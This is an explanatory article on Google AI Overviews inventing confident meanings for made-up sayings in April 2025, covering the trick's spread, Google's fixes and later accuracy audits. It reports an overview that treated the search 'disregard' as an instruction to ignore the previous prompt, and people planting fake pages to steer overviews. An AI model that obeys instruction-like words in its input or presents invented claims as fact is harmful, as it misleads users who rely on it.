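# Google AI Overviews and the made-up sayings of April 2025

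## What users found in April 2025

In April 2025, people using Google Search found that they could type in a saying they had just invented, add the word "meaning", and get back a confident explanation of it. The best-known example is the made-up saying "You can't lick a badger twice". Google put an AI-written answer at the top of the results page that defined it as an idiom meaning you can't "trick or deceive someone a second time". Tangermann's article for the technology site Futurism, *You Can’t Lick a Badger Twice*, quotes the rest of the answer, which presents the phrase as a warning that someone who fell for a trick once is unlikely to fall for it again.

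For about a week, the search was a popular game on social media, and technology sites found it easy to write about. The error was small, but it is unusually well documented because so many people posted their results.

### What an AI Overview is

The answer about the badger was an AI Overview, a summary that Google's software writes and shows above the ordinary results for some searches. Google announced in May 2024 that it would bring the feature to everyone in the United States. By March 2025 more than a billion people were using it, according to an explainer Google published that month, *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025).

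An ordinary results page is a ranked list of links to pages that people wrote, and the reader decides which to trust. If nobody has ever written about a phrase, the list tends to make that clear, because it is empty or filled with pages about something else. An AI Overview is new text composed for that one search, with links to a few supporting pages. In April 2025, the overview and the list could contradict each other on the same screen. *Hilarious gibberish or AI's fatal flaw?* (2025), from the phone site Android Authority, describes what happened when one of the site's writers searched for some invented phrases. The results page showed both an explanation of the phrase and a notice that Google had found no results for its exact wording.

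Google uses a customised version of Gemini, its own language model, to write the text of an overview. A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to produce likely continuations. It takes the text so far, which here includes the user's search, and gives a probability to every word or piece of a word that might come next. It then picks one of the likelier candidates, adds it to the text and starts again. None of these steps involves looking anything up. The Daily Dot's *‘Banana slurp’ and ‘Cyclops vibing’* (2025) applies this to slang: the model produces the most likely definition of a term, real or not, because it imitates the pattern of existing slang definitions.

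Grounding means tying a model's answer to web pages that the search engine has retrieved, which the answer then cites. Google's *AI Overviews*, a blog post from May 2024, says that the company's ranking systems find relevant pages and that the overview should show only information that the top results back up. On this basis, Google wrote in May 2024 and again in March 2025 that AI Overviews generally don't "hallucinate" as similar products might.

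"Hallucination" is the usual word for fluent, confident output with no basis in fact or in any source. "Confabulation" is a better word, because a hallucination is a false perception and the program perceives nothing. Grounding can reduce confabulation only when there is something to retrieve. There is no page to find for a saying that someone made up a minute ago, which people in the search business call a data void.

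The searches also shared a false premise, which is an untrue assumption contained in a question. Asking what "you can't lick a badger twice" means assumes that it is a saying people use to mean something. Typing "meaning" after the phrase makes the same assumption. A good answer would have started by rejecting that assumption.

### Who found the trick

The historian Greg Jenner, whom many retellings credit with the discovery, attributed it to someone else. His post on the social network Bluesky begins "Someone on Threads noticed", referring to Meta's rival network, and then offers the badger saying as his own attempt. The copy embedded in Nerds Chalk's *Looks Like Google’s AI Overviews is Fabricating Meanings for Made-Up Idioms* is timestamped 10:15 UTC on 23 April. Engadget's *You can trick Google's AI Overviews into explaining made-up idioms* names Jenner's Bluesky account as its source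 and mentions nobody earlier, and other sites took the story from Engadget.

The Threads user was probably Meaghan Wilson-Anastasios, an author. Tangermann traces the trick to her post from the weekend of 19 and 20 April. She had asked for the meaning of "peanut butter platform heels" and received an answer about a scientific experiment that turned peanut butter into diamonds. The software developer Simon Willison, who tried the trick for his weblog on 23 April, also tentatively traced it to her account. He had seen no earlier example, but there may have been one.

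Search Engine Journal's *AI Overviews Glitch May Hint at Google's Algorithm* reports that the search specialist Lily Ray reposted another person's tweet showing Google giving confident answers to nonsense phrases, and called the habit "AI-splaining". Her post dates from 20 April, so by the end of that weekend the trick was on X as well as on Threads. None of these reports establishes whether the person who wrote the tweet had seen Wilson-Anastasios's post. The trick is so simple that two people could easily have discovered it separately.

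The Daily Dot, which covers internet culture, also published an article before Jenner's post. It appeared on the morning of Tuesday 22 April, nearly 21 hours before he posted the badger saying on Bluesky. Its writers credited no one. They wrote that they had noticed most searches now brought up a summary, so they began typing nonsense followed by "meaning" into Google. The article already included a statement from Google about such searches.

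Jenner added the phrase "You can't lick a badger twice", which has the length and rhythm of a real proverb. Google's answer to it also sounds like something a grandparent might have meant. Neither is true of peanut butter platform heels. Wired covered the story the same day, 23 April, and the badger appeared in Futurism's headline and in the subheadings at Engadget and Android Authority. By then most readers were learning about the trick and the phrase together, which is probably why both came to look like Jenner's.

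### Why it spread

Anyone with a browser could repeat the trick in a few seconds, provided that Google offered AI Overviews where they lived. Laptop Mag's *Google's AI Overview is hallucinating again, this time with hilarious fake idioms* (2025) advises readers that "explanation" or "backstory" works in place of "meaning", and that they can also alter a real proverb, as in "When life gives you cats, make pasta". Willison improvised "A swan won't prevent a hurricane" and got a short essay on accepting what one cannot control, which explained the swan and the hurricane separately. Tangermann put his own name into a made-up saying, and Google's answer explained that too.

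It helped that users could spot these errors without checking anything. They had invented the sayings themselves, so they already knew that the sayings had no established meaning. Catching a language model in an ordinary mistake takes some knowledge of the subject, or at least the patience to look it up.

Whether an invented phrase got an AI Overview, and what the overview said about it, was partly a matter of chance. Google's systems decide automatically whether to show one, which the company calls triggering, and some invented phrases triggered nothing. Others produced a hedged answer. In the Daily Dot's tests, "cyclops vibing" was defined as humorous internet slang for being in a good place, while "fishy flapjacking" was correctly identified as not a standard phrase and "flurp dorping" was described as something that somebody might have made up. The overview for "trash booting" described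 a computer restarting because of a memory problem, but the same search produced no overview a little over an hour later. Tangermann's article contains two unrelated readings of "the bicycle eats first", one about eating carbohydrates before a ride and the other about learning to balance before trying anything harder.

Variation like this makes any single screenshot hard to verify afterwards, and Google had complained in 2024 that many of the odd overviews then circulating were fakes. But the phenomenon itself is not in doubt in April 2025, because reporters at many outlets made up their own phrases and published the answers they received, which were all similar to those on social media.

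People had already been collecting strange overviews for some time. *AI Overview jokes* (2025), a February post on the linguistics blog Language Log, describes a "minor social- and mass-media fad" for them. One favourite was the search "is tripe kosher", which for a while got the answer that it depends on the religion of the cow. Another asked for chemical elements that end in "um" but not "ium", and the errors changed from one attempt to the next. The post suggests that results may have kept changing because Google was making repairs behind the scenes, or because of the randomness in how a language model picks its words. In March a commenter traced the line about the cow to a joke on the website of the Tripe Marketing Board. If that is right, the overview had presented a joke as fact. The badger answer had no such source, since there was nothing on the web about licking badgers twice.

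The researcher Advait Sarkar had proposed an explanation for this pastime before the badger saying spread. In *Gluing Pizza, Eating Rocks, and Counting Rs in Strawberry*, Sarkar (2025) observes that people who ask an AI system how many rocks to eat want an answer to talk about, not advice. For that purpose, a silly answer is the correct one. Sarkar adds that a query must reliably produce a wrong answer before it can become widely shared, or newcomers who try it will be disappointed.

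The April episode fits the first part of this very well and the condition less well, because the answers were not reliable. But people were sharing a method for inventing searches, so someone whose phrase brought up nothing could make up another, whereas the rock question stopped working once Google had dealt with it. The method also gave each person an answer that nobody else had, which was better to post than a joke others had already shared.

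### How the press covered it

Sarkar remarks that silly AI answers make ideal material for online media. In most of the articles, the writer describes the trick, tries a few phrases and prints the results. Tom's Guide's *Google AI is now hallucinating idioms* lists five phrases, including "Don't milk the ghost cow" and "Always pack extra batteries for your milkshake". Laptop Mag judged the whole thing "goofy and relatively harmless". BGR's *Google AI Overviews’ embarrassing new problem is even funnier than pizza glue* (2025) treats it as a humiliation for Google, though a less dangerous one than the overview that had recommended glue on pizza the year before. Its author, who was not seeing AI Overviews in the European Union, took the examples from other sites and social media.

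Other writers used the joke to raise complaints they already had. The Daily Dot went on to discuss the electricity that AI systems consume, and Tangermann the visitors that websites lose when Google answers a question itself. HotHardware's *Google's Gemini AI Is Making Up Idiom Definitions And They're Hilarious* raises a concern about people who search for medical advice and get their answer from the same feature. These complaints don't depend on the badger saying, which is not much evidence for any of them.

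The episode does support one objection, which Jenner raised and Android Authority took up on 24 April. People use Google to check quotations or track down phrases they half remember. They don't know whether the phrase is real, so a fluent explanation of a made-up one will mislead them, though it could never mislead the person who invented it. A small notice under the answers warned that generative AI is experimental, but Android Authority thought this was too weak a safeguard.

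A milder article on the same site that day, Android Authority's *Here's what's going on with Google's funny explanations of made-up expressions* (2025), points out that new expressions appear all the time and that people often misremember old ones, so a search engine cannot easily tell a new or garbled saying from a nonsensical one. A reader who comes across "an empty cat is worth a dog's ransom" might well want help working out what the speaker could have meant, and the article finds the overviews fairly good at that. It criticizes them because users could not see whether Google was citing somebody or guessing. This seems the fairer complaint, since the same explanation of the badger saying would have been fine if Google had presented it as an interpretation of a phrase it could not find anywhere.

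A few outlets ran their own tests. Straight Arrow News' *Users catch Google AI Overviews inventing fake facts* describes a search for "milk the thunder" in which the overview cited an article on odd English phrases. The reporter checked the article, which discussed stealing someone's thunder and crying over spilt milk but never mentioned milking the thunder. When the reporter repeated the search, Google showed different sources. Search Engine Journal, a trade publication, asked four AI systems about a "parallel puppy" technique for catching striped bass, which does not exist. The AI Overview and ChatGPT both described how to do it, while Anthropic's Claude and Google's own Gemini 2.5 Pro did not. One question, asked once, is too small a test to rank the systems, but it shows that the fault was not unique to Google and that some models of the time could avoid it.

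By 28 April, Google appeared to have switched off the overviews, at least temporarily, for uncommon or invented phrases followed by "meaning", according to *Adding One Word To Searches Makes Google's AI Spout Pure, Unfiltered Nonsense* (Felton, 2025).

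## What the invented explanations got wrong

An explanation of a saying can contain four separate claims: that the words could have a certain meaning, that people use the phrase as an established saying, that it came from a particular place or event, and that the linked web pages support the text. Any of these can be true when the others are false. A reader can usually judge the meaning by thinking about the words, but has to look for people who have used the phrase to find out whether it is a saying, look for the earliest of them to find out where it came from, and open the linked pages to check whether they support the text.

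The interpretation was often the best part of an answer, so most reports in April 2025 were too broad in calling the entire answer a hallucination.

### The badger

Google's interpretation of "You can't lick a badger twice" is defensible. Merriam-Webster gives "to get the better of" as one meaning of *lick*, so the phrase can mean that nobody can beat the same badger twice. Google's answer was about deceiving someone rather than defeating them, but tricking a person is one way of getting the better of them. The "twice" also recalls a real proverb about deception, "Fool me once, shame on you; fool me twice, shame on me".

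Other interpretations would work just as well. Badgers bite, so someone who literally licked one might be too badly hurt to do it again. Jenner made the phrase up, so there is no record of how people use it to show which interpretation is right. An interpretation of an invented saying can be natural or strained, but it's hard to see how it could be false unless it is presented as what the inventor meant.

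The false claim is in the first two words of the answer Tangermann quotes, "The idiom". An idiom is an expression that a group of speakers already uses with an agreed meaning, and no such group existed. The next sentence, which begins "It's a warning", repeats the mistake by describing how speakers use the phrase. Engadget also faulted the assumption that the phrase was established, though it called the interpretation a logical attempt.

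Google's results page could contain evidence against the overview, such as the notice Android Authority saw that the phrase had no exact match. The site took this as practically a confession that Google had invented the meaning. That goes a little far, since an exact-phrase search also fails when someone gets one word of a real saying wrong. But the missing match was a good reason not to write "the idiom", and Google left users to notice the discrepancy and draw the conclusion themselves.

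### Peanut butter and diamonds

"Peanut butter platform heels" isn't a sentence, and it has no obvious figurative meaning. The answer Wilson-Anastasios received offered an origin instead, an experiment in which peanut butter "was used to demonstrate the creation of diamonds". The experiment is real, although it sounds more far-fetched than the other explanations.

Malcolm McMahon, a professor at Edinburgh University, told Aggour in *From peanut butter to diamonds* that any material containing a lot of carbon will turn into diamond at high enough pressure and temperature. McMahon said Robert Wentorf Jr. first did this in the United States in December 1955, using peanut butter, roofing tar and maple wood, among other materials. Wentorf reported that the peanut butter diamonds were green, which McMahon put down to the nitrogen in peanuts. McMahon described the Edinburgh version as a fun demonstration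 for students, which is close to the wording of Google's answer.

Dan Frost, of the Bayerisches Geoinstitut in Germany, also made a diamond from peanut butter while trying to reproduce the conditions deep inside the Earth. Mental Floss' *Scientist Turns Peanut Butter into Diamonds* quotes Frost as saying that escaping hydrogen destroyed the experiment, but only after the peanut butter had become diamond. Yirka's (2014) *Geo-researchers making diamonds out of odd materials, including peanut butter* describes the same work as a publicity stunt and wrongly names David Robson, the BBC's reporter, as the team's leader. People also make mistakes on web pages, but this one is easy to trace because the article names the BBC story it relies on.

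Google's answer invented the connection between the experiment and the phrase. None of these articles mentions platform heels, but the Mental Floss article on Frost uses the term "stiletto heel effect" for squeezing a sample between two diamonds, and so does an older Mental Floss item about the Edinburgh work, *Peanut Butter Diamonds, Air-Conditioned Shirts and On-Demand Amnesia*. A stiletto heel presses hard on the floor because the wearer's weight rests on a tiny area. A page containing both "peanut butter" and "heel" would be a natural match for the search, and this may be how the diamonds got into the answer. This is a guess, since Tangermann's article doesn't show which pages Google linked to, and the words "peanut butter" might have been enough. A platform shoe would be a poor illustration of the effect, because its broad sole spreads the weight out.

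An error like this is harder to catch than the one about the badger, because a reader who doubted the answer and looked up the experiment would find it, and might reasonably conclude that the rest was true too.

Other answers gave origins with less basis. The linguist Arnold Zwicky, in *Hallucinated proverbs*, quotes Wired's report that an overview had traced "never throw a poodle at a pig" to the Bible, perhaps because of the saying about casting pearls before swine. A reader of Zwicky's blog searched for the meaning of "You can't get a song out of Mitzi" and got no overview. Google's drop-down menu then suggested adding "origin", and that search produced an overview connecting the saying to the name Mitzi, a German nickname for Maria that supposedly has to do with bitterness. On a second attempt, the overview contradicted the first by stating that the saying had no specific origin, but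 it too wrongly treated the phrase as an established saying, calling it "a common idiom".

### Links to pages about something else

Google's explanation of "A swan won't prevent a hurricane" described the swan as "a symbol of something small, harmless, and insignificant", which cannot stop a vast and destructive event. Willison got two links with this explanation. One led to a LinkedIn post from October 2024 whose title presents Hurricane Milton as a possible "black swan event". The other led to the 2014 article "Coping with Black Swans" on the insurance site Carrier Management. In writing about risk, a black swan is a rare event with severe consequences that hardly anyone saw coming.

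Willison had made up the phrase on the spot, so the linked pages, from 2014 and 2024, could hardly have been about it. The pages don't fit Google's interpretation either. In the title of the LinkedIn post, the hurricane is the swan, whereas in the overview the swan is a feeble creature that fails to stop the hurricane. If the model had taken its explanation from these pages, it would probably have mentioned disasters that nobody predicted. It seems more likely that the search engine found pages that shared a word or two with the phrase, and that the model used little from them. Willison called the links completely unrelated and complained that they made the answer look more credible than it was.

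Straight Arrow News had the same problem with "milk the thunder", which was missing from the page that the overview cited. That page, EF English Live's *Weird English phrases and their meaning*, lists fourteen expressions for people learning English. Number twelve, "crying over spilt milk", is about worrying over things that have already happened. Number fourteen, "steal someone's thunder", is about taking credit for another person's work, and its entry tells the story of John Dennis, a playwright who accused a theatre of stealing his device for making the sound of thunder. "Milk" is a noun in the list but presumably a verb in the invented phrase, as in milking a situation for all it's worth.

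EF English Live's page is a mostly sound guide to the expressions it covers, but "milk the thunder" isn't one of them. The page's title refers to odd phrases and their meanings, so anyone who saw it beneath the overview would have good reason to expect the saying there, and would have to read the whole list to find out it was missing. Straight Arrow News doesn't print Google's definition, so the test can be used to assess only the link. But the sources changed when the reporter searched again, which suggests that the definition wasn't based on any particular page. It would take an audit of many searches, rather than two cases, to establish how often AI Overviews cited pages that didn't support them.

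Irrelevant links do some harm even when the interpretation is sensible. A link beneath an explanation implies that someone has written about the saying, which makes the false claim that the saying exists more believable.

### The loose dog

Brian Barrett's Wired article of 23 April included the invented phrase "a loose dog won't surf". An overview had explained it as a playful way of saying that something is unlikely to happen or work out. When Zwicky searched for the phrase after reading the article, at least one web page, Barrett's, already discussed it, and the overview cited that page.

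The new answer called the phrase "a playful idiom invented by Google AI Overviews" and repeated the meaning that Barrett had quoted. It then described the phrase as a nonsensical statement that illustrates how AI invents phrases and gives them plausible meanings. The meaning now had a source, but that source was press coverage of Google's own earlier text.

The cited article supported the interpretation, at least as a record of what an overview had once contained, but not the account of the phrase's origin. Barrett's opening lines explain that the user types in a made-up phrase and Google supplies the meaning. Zwicky credits the phrase to Barrett and calls the overview's version "significantly inaccurate". The answer was also inconsistent about whether the saying exists, and Zwicky objects that a phrase can't both indicate that something is unlikely and be a nonsensical statement.

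Still, this was probably the most useful of the five answers. A reader would have learned that the phrase was some sort of nonsense connected with AI Overviews, and could have clicked through to an accurate account of it. Google need not have changed its software to produce this improvement, since Barrett's article had filled the data void by putting something relevant on the web.

### How far the answers can be defended

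Android Authority defended the overviews as reasonable guesses at a speaker's meaning. That defence covers only the interpretations, not the false claims that the badger saying is an idiom, that platform heels are connected with diamonds, and that "milk the thunder" appears on a page that lacks it.

The interpretations varied widely in quality. Engadget tried "You can't open a peanut butter jar with two left feet", and the overview explained that some things require skill or dexterity. This is a good reading, because "two left feet" is a real expression for clumsiness. For "You can't golf without a fish", the overview suggested that the fish was a golf ball, which might resemble a fish "due to its shape". Tangermann's article includes an answer about "never wash a rabbit in a cabbage" that turns into advice on rabbit care in which the cabbage plays no part, with a warning about stripping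 the fur of its natural oils.

Sarkar calls this way of excusing a silly answer the "alternative context defence", which means finding a context in which the answer would have been right. For instance, an AI system that wrongly ranks the number 9.11 above 9.9 would be right if these were software versions. Sarkar considers the defence brittle because saying which context is meant may not fix the error, while a slight rewording that adds no context often does. Sarkar also objects that the defence shifts the blame to the user for supposedly failing to think of the right context.

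Android Authority asked whether anyone should be surprised that Google fails when people deliberately try to trick it. But a person who has half heard a phrase may type exactly the same words as a prankster. The defence of the badger interpretation is stronger than Sarkar's example because it needs no special context. "What could this mean?" is an ordinary question, and Google's text was a decent answer to it.

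The site's own criticism, that users could not tell citing from guessing, still holds despite its defence. The overviews wrote guesses in the form of dictionary entries, which normally report how people use a phrase. Sometimes they added links, as a report would.

### A better answer

Google's software could already produce more careful wording. The overview that The Daily Dot got for "flurp dorping" began with the statement that it "doesn't appear to be a recognized term or phrase", followed by a note that its meaning was difficult to determine without more context. But hedging alone is not enough. The overview for "banana slurp" was full of "could potentially" and "it's also possible", but its first sentence called the phrase "a slang term that is not a common saying". The hedges covered what the slang meant and how many people used it, but not whether it was slang at all.

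Declaring flatly that a phrase doesn't exist would also be a mistake. Zwicky recalls a newspaper comic strip in which a character named Jeremy makes up the idiom "had the radish" to see whether it will catch on. Wolfgang Mieder, a scholar of proverbs, recognized it as an expression that some people in Vermont use for something that is spent or done for. Neither inventing a phrase nor searching for it can prove that nobody else has used it, so Google can safely report only that its search found nothing.

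On the morning when Jenner tried the badger saying, a good answer would have given no origin. It would have needed only one link, to a dictionary entry for "lick". It might have read:

> This search found no page that uses "you can't lick a badger twice" as a saying. It may be a new or local expression, a garbled version of another one, or somebody's invention. "Lick" can mean "defeat", so a speaker might mean that anyone you have beaten or tricked once will be ready for you next time. If you read or heard it, the context will be a better guide to its meaning.

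## Google's explanation and its fixes

Google had faced a similar problem eleven months earlier. In May 2024, soon after AI Overviews reached everyone in the United States, people shared one that suggested using glue to keep cheese on a pizza and another that recommended eating at least one rock a day. Liz Reid, head of Google Search, responded in the blog post in which Google also explained how the feature works.

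Reid's example of a data void was the question of how many rocks to eat. She wrote that practically nobody had asked it before the screenshots spread, and that hardly anything on the web took it seriously. One of the few pages on the subject was a satirical article that a geological software company had republished on its website, and the overview repeated the article's advice and linked to it. The glue advice came from a discussion forum, where Reid said some of the material was sarcastic or written to provoke.

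Google made more than a dozen technical changes in response. It limited the use of satire and of forum posts that could mislead, and restricted overviews for searches where they weren't proving helpful. The change most relevant to the badger saying was "better detection mechanisms for nonsensical queries that shouldn't show an AI Overview". Reid added that Google looks for updates that help with whole groups of searches, including ones it hasn't seen yet, rather than fixing searches one at a time.

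Google had also worked on questions with false premises before. Its featured snippets are passages copied from a web page into a box above the other results. When someone asked when Snoopy assassinated Abraham Lincoln, the box highlighted the correct date of Lincoln's assassination, which made it look as though Snoopy had done it. Google trained its systems to detect such questions better and cut the number of snippets shown for them by 40%. The problem came back with AI-written answers. According to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Rolls Out Updates To The Search Generative Experience Including Algorithm Improvements* (2023), Google acknowledged that the experimental forerunner of AI Overviews could produce an answer that "unfortunately appears to validate said premise", and announced improvements.

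The badger saying got past a system that Google had already tried to protect against both nonsense and false premises. Google didn't explain in its post how the 2024 filter recognized nonsense, but an invented proverb would be hard to detect. "You can't lick a badger twice" is a grammatical sentence made of common words. The Snoopy question conflicts with what thousands of pages say about who shot Lincoln, but no page says that the badger saying doesn't exist, so the software would have to infer that from finding nothing.

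### The statement of April 2025

In a statement to Android Authority on 24 April 2025, Google began by saying that when people "do nonsensical or 'false premise' searches", its systems look for the most relevant results in the limited material that the web offers. Google groups these two kinds of search together, but they need different answers. A string of random letters is nonsensical, and there is little to say about it. The badger search made sense but had a false premise, as does a search by someone who misremembers a proverb and wants help finding the real one.

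Google added that this is "true of Search overall". Any search engine struggles when there is nothing to find, but an ordinary list of poor matches doesn't define the phrase.

Google said in its statement that "in some cases" an overview will appear for these searches too, to provide helpful context. It also told Android Authority that it tries to show one only when Search has a certain degree of confidence that the summary would be helpful and of high quality, and that it keeps adjusting the cutoff. Raising the cutoff removes bad overviews but also some good ones. Google doesn't publish the criteria or the thresholds, as *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) points out, so nobody outside the company can tell what this confidence measures. The badger answer should have passed if it mainly measures how well the text answers the question, but failed badly if it measures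 how well web pages support the text.

The last part of the statement defends the feature as a whole. Google repeats that "top web results" back up the overviews and says that their accuracy is "on par" with featured snippets. Reid made the same comparison in May 2024. At the time, 9to5Google's *Google explains AI Overviews' viral mistakes and updates, defends accuracy* noted that Google had shared no data to support it, and The Decoder's *Google admits flaws in its "AI overviews"* argued that neutral investigators would have to check the claim.

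Even if the comparison is right, it does little to explain the made-up sayings. A featured snippet can be wrong or answer a different question from the one someone asked, but it copies its words from a web page. It could not have defined the badger saying, because there was no definition to copy. The two features could be wrong equally often and still make different kinds of errors. One of them could also do badly on a rare type of search without much effect on its average over all searches.

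### What a data void explains

Alongside the statement, Google told Android Authority that some searches fall into data voids, which it called a challenge for every search engine. It said it had rolled out changes to limit overviews in these cases.

Google's explanation is correct but incomplete. It accounts for the absence of a good source, and probably for the irrelevant links that Willison got with his swan saying. It doesn't account for the words "the idiom", which assert that the saying exists. With the same lack of relevant pages, Google's software could have shown no overview, reported that it had found nothing, or offered an interpretation labelled as a guess. The language model produced the assertion, and a full explanation would have to cover why it did so and why nothing stopped the assertion from reaching the page.

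Reid's 2024 post lists a shortage of good information among the "other reasons" for bad overviews, separate from making things up. That distinction fits the overview about eating rocks, which accurately summarized a ridiculous page, but not the one about the badger saying, which made up a meaning when good information was lacking.

When little has been written about a subject, people can also deliberately fill the gap. The Miami Herald's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, a reprint of a 2026 New York Times article, describes an experiment by Thomas Germain, who co-hosts a BBC podcast. Germain published a blog post ranking the best technology journalists at eating hot dogs. He put himself first, citing a South Dakota championship that never took place. A day later, Google's answer to a search on the subject also ranked him first and cited the fictional win.

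Google replied that its spam protections block the overwhelming majority of spam, and that most such examples are "unrealistic searches that people wouldn't actually do". That description fits the hot dog example better than it fits a search reported by the investigative newsroom ProPublica. Its reporter was looking into Brownsville Energy Storage Terminals, a registered company whose website appears to be entirely fictional, including the company history and job postings. When the reporter searched for an award mentioned on the site, the overview named the company among the award's "recent notable recipients" and praised the company's rapid expansion.

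A careful person would look up an award before sending money to an unfamiliar company. The overview seems to have made the company's own boast look like independent confirmation. A filter for searches with no relevant results might not catch this, because this search does find a page. The software would need to detect that everything it found could be traced back to the company.

### Turning the overview off

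The patch Felton reported on 28 April 2025 stopped answers like the one that explained "rainbow trout in a chocolate volcano" as a metaphor for a surprising combination. It also seems to have removed overviews for phrases that were merely uncommon, which they might have explained correctly.

Some evidence suggests that the patch depended on how people worded the search. When a reader of Zwicky's blog ran the search about Mitzi, Google showed overviews if the query included "origin" but not if it included "meaning", which would fit a filter that looked for "meaning". The difference could also be chance, since overviews had been appearing and disappearing for identical searches all along, and one person's attempts are too few to establish a rule.

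Zwicky's experience shows that a search can still be useful without an invented definition. When he searched for "Mama doesn't do the frug" with "meaning", he got information about the frug, a real dance, and a suggestion that he might have meant "do the drug", but no claim that the phrase was a proverb.

Suppressing an overview hides the text but leaves the model as likely as before to write that an invented phrase is an idiom, so the mistake can return when a search is worded in a way the filter doesn't cover. With abstention, the overview would still appear but would say that Google had found no such saying. Someone who had half heard a phrase would learn more from that than from a missing overview, which could mean that the saying doesn't exist, that Google considers the topic sensitive, or that no overview triggered this time.

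Suppression is faster and avoids the risk of a confident denial, which is one way abstention can go wrong. The New York Times article describes an overview that said there was no record of Yo-Yo Ma's induction into the Classical Music Hall of Fame, even though it linked to the organization's website, which lists him as an inductee.

Google appears to have suppressed overviews again in May 2026, when they failed on some ordinary dictionary searches. According to Android Authority's *Google's AI Overviews are so confused* (2026), a search for "disregard" returned a reply saying it would ignore the previous prompt and start fresh. "Ignore", "forget" and "remember" caused similar problems, and adding "definition" didn't help. Google said its overviews were "misinterpreting some action-related queries" and that a fix would follow soon. By that Friday afternoon, The Verge (2026) found no overview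 for "disregard", and the page began with news stories about the fault.

This error differed from the one with the badger saying, since "disregard" is a real word with plenty of definitions online. The model probably received the search term as part of its input and treated it as an instruction. But someone looking up a word again got text unrelated to any dictionary definition, and Google's first visible fix was to remove the overview.

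### Empty results in 2026

By October 2026, Google was showing overviews even on some pages with no results. In *Google AI Overviews For No Search Results & Typos*, Schwartz (2026) describes searching for a made-up string that looked like a bad typo. Google returned an overview saying the string "might have been a typo or random keyboard input" and inviting him to explain what he needed. Schwartz thought Google had been doing this for some time, and wrote that overviews often appear when Search can't match a query to specific pages.

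That is hard to reconcile with a general policy of keeping overviews out of data voids. Google may have relaxed the restriction of April 2025, or the restriction may always have been limited to certain searches. The typo message is still a form of abstention, because it doesn't present the query as meaningful. Schwartz complains in the same article that AI rarely admits to not knowing, though his own example comes fairly close to such an admission.

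However, random letters are easier to detect than an invented proverb, because a system can recognize them from the spelling alone. An invented proverb is spelled correctly and usually has a possible meaning. Schwartz's search therefore doesn't show how an overview would have responded to a new badger saying in October 2026.

Google published a fuller account of its procedure the following month, in Google's *Attribution and Factuality in Search Generative AI Features*. Schwartz (2026), in *Google Explains How Links Are Selected & Shown In AI Overviews*, quotes the main steps:

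1. Google's systems examine the ranked results to make sure that they are relevant to the search, and give the model snippets from them.
2. The model may run related searches to cover different parts of the query, which Google calls "query fan-out".
3. The model writes its answer from what these searches found, then cites pages that support the information. Google calls this "corroboration".
4. Google's systems choose which of the supporting links to display, and how.

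The document also describes checks that Google applies before it shows a response. If they work as described, they have at least two chances to catch an invented saying. First, Google should find nothing relevant when it examines the search results. Second, related searches might turn up a dictionary entry for "lick" or a page about "Fool me once" that could support part of an interpretation, but no page could corroborate the claim that the phrase is an idiom. Whether that claim still appears depends on whether Google withholds individual claims that lack support. Outside researchers have measured how often unsupported claims get through.

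### Testing the accuracy claim

In the larger of two recent audits, Xu and colleagues collected trending searches from Google Trends over 40 days in March and April 2026 and ran 55,393 of them from the United States. An overview appeared for 13.7% of those searches. The rate was 64.7% for searches that began with a question word such as "how" or "what", and 9.5% for the rest.

By that rule, "you can't lick a badger twice meaning" isn't a question, because it begins with "you". But longer searches also triggered overviews more often, and 38.7% of non-questions of six words or more produced one. An invented saying followed by "meaning" resembles those searches, at least in form.

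Xu and colleagues then used a language model to split the overviews into 98,020 separate claims and compare each one with the full text of the cited pages. They found 11.0% unsupported. Cited pages contradicted 2.7% of all claims and disagreed with one another about 1.4%. No cited page addressed the remaining unsupported claims, 7.0% of the total. This group would include a statement that calls a made-up saying an idiom. Two people checked a sample of 100 of the model's verdicts and agreed with 98 of them.

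The 11.0% is better read as an upper estimate. The audit didn't retrieve pages from social media sites, and if those pages supported every doubtful claim in the overviews that cited them, the figure would fall to about 5.3%. Weather forecasts also changed between the search and the check, and an unsupported claim may still be true.

Google's phrase "top web results" also doesn't fully match the audit's findings. On average, 29.8% of the sites cited in an overview were missing from the first page of ordinary results for the same search. These sites scored slightly higher on the audit's measure of credibility than the cited sites that did appear there.

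The AI company Oumi did the other audit at the request of the New York Times. It analysed 4,326 searches using SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of difficult factual questions with known answers. According to the Miami Herald reprint, the overviews answered 85% correctly in October 2025 and 91% in February 2026, after Google moved to a newer version of Gemini. Over the same period, the share of correct answers whose links didn't fully support them rose from 37% to 56%. Oumi itself reports that 67% of individual claims were supported, far below the 89% that Xu and colleagues found.

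Part of the gap is probably because Oumi compared each claim only with the passage Google linked to, while Xu and colleagues used the whole page. Oumi's questions were also harder than typical trending searches, more than half of which were about sport.

Google rejected Oumi's results. In The Deep View's *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* (2026), a Google spokesperson objects that the study used one AI to grade another, relied on an old benchmark full of errors, and didn't reflect what people search for. Oumi answered that Gemini models score within about three percentage points of each other on SimpleQA and on Google's corrected version, so errors in the benchmark can't explain much. Oumi had also checked its AI judges by hand, though one sample it describes had only 25 overviews. The objection about realistic searches is the strongest, but it applies much less to Xu and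 colleagues, who used searches that were popular at the time.

Neither audit measured featured snippets, so their results can't confirm or refute Google's claim that the two features are equally accurate. The audits also didn't measure nonsense queries. Trending searches are queries that many people are making at once, not phrases that nobody has typed before. SimpleQA's questions all have answers, so a system could score perfectly on it without ever rejecting a premise.

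The averages may be particularly misleading for invented sayings. In Google's own tests, the Gemini 3 model gave incorrect information 28% of the time. The company told the New York Times that AI Overviews did better because they draw on its search engine first. That advantage disappears in a data void.

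## Why language models accept a false premise

When Google's search engine finds nothing relevant, the answer depends mostly on what the language model does on its own. Research offers three explanations for why a model might define the phrase instead of questioning it: the wording of the search invites a definition, training rewards guessing, and familiar words may set off a false signal that the model knows the answer. All three could be true. The first has the most direct support because researchers can change only the wording of a question and keep everything else the same.

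### The wording of the question

In written text, an explanation nearly always follows a question about what a phrase means, so a model is likely to define the badger saying rather than object to it when someone types "meaning" after it. Linguists call it accommodation when a listener quietly accepts what a speaker takes for granted. *Accommodation and Epistemic Vigilance* (Cheng, Hawkins and Jurafsky, 2026) applies the idea to models that fail to challenge harmful beliefs.

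In *PhantomBench*, Jung and Gonen (2026) tested how much the wording of a question matters. They built more than 60,000 terms and names by recombining pieces of real ones, such as "entermolecule chemistry". They discarded any that appeared in a huge collection of web pages, books and academic papers, then asked six models about the rest. The models treated the invented term or name as real 16.2% of the time when asked whether it existed, and 33.4% of the time when asked what it meant.

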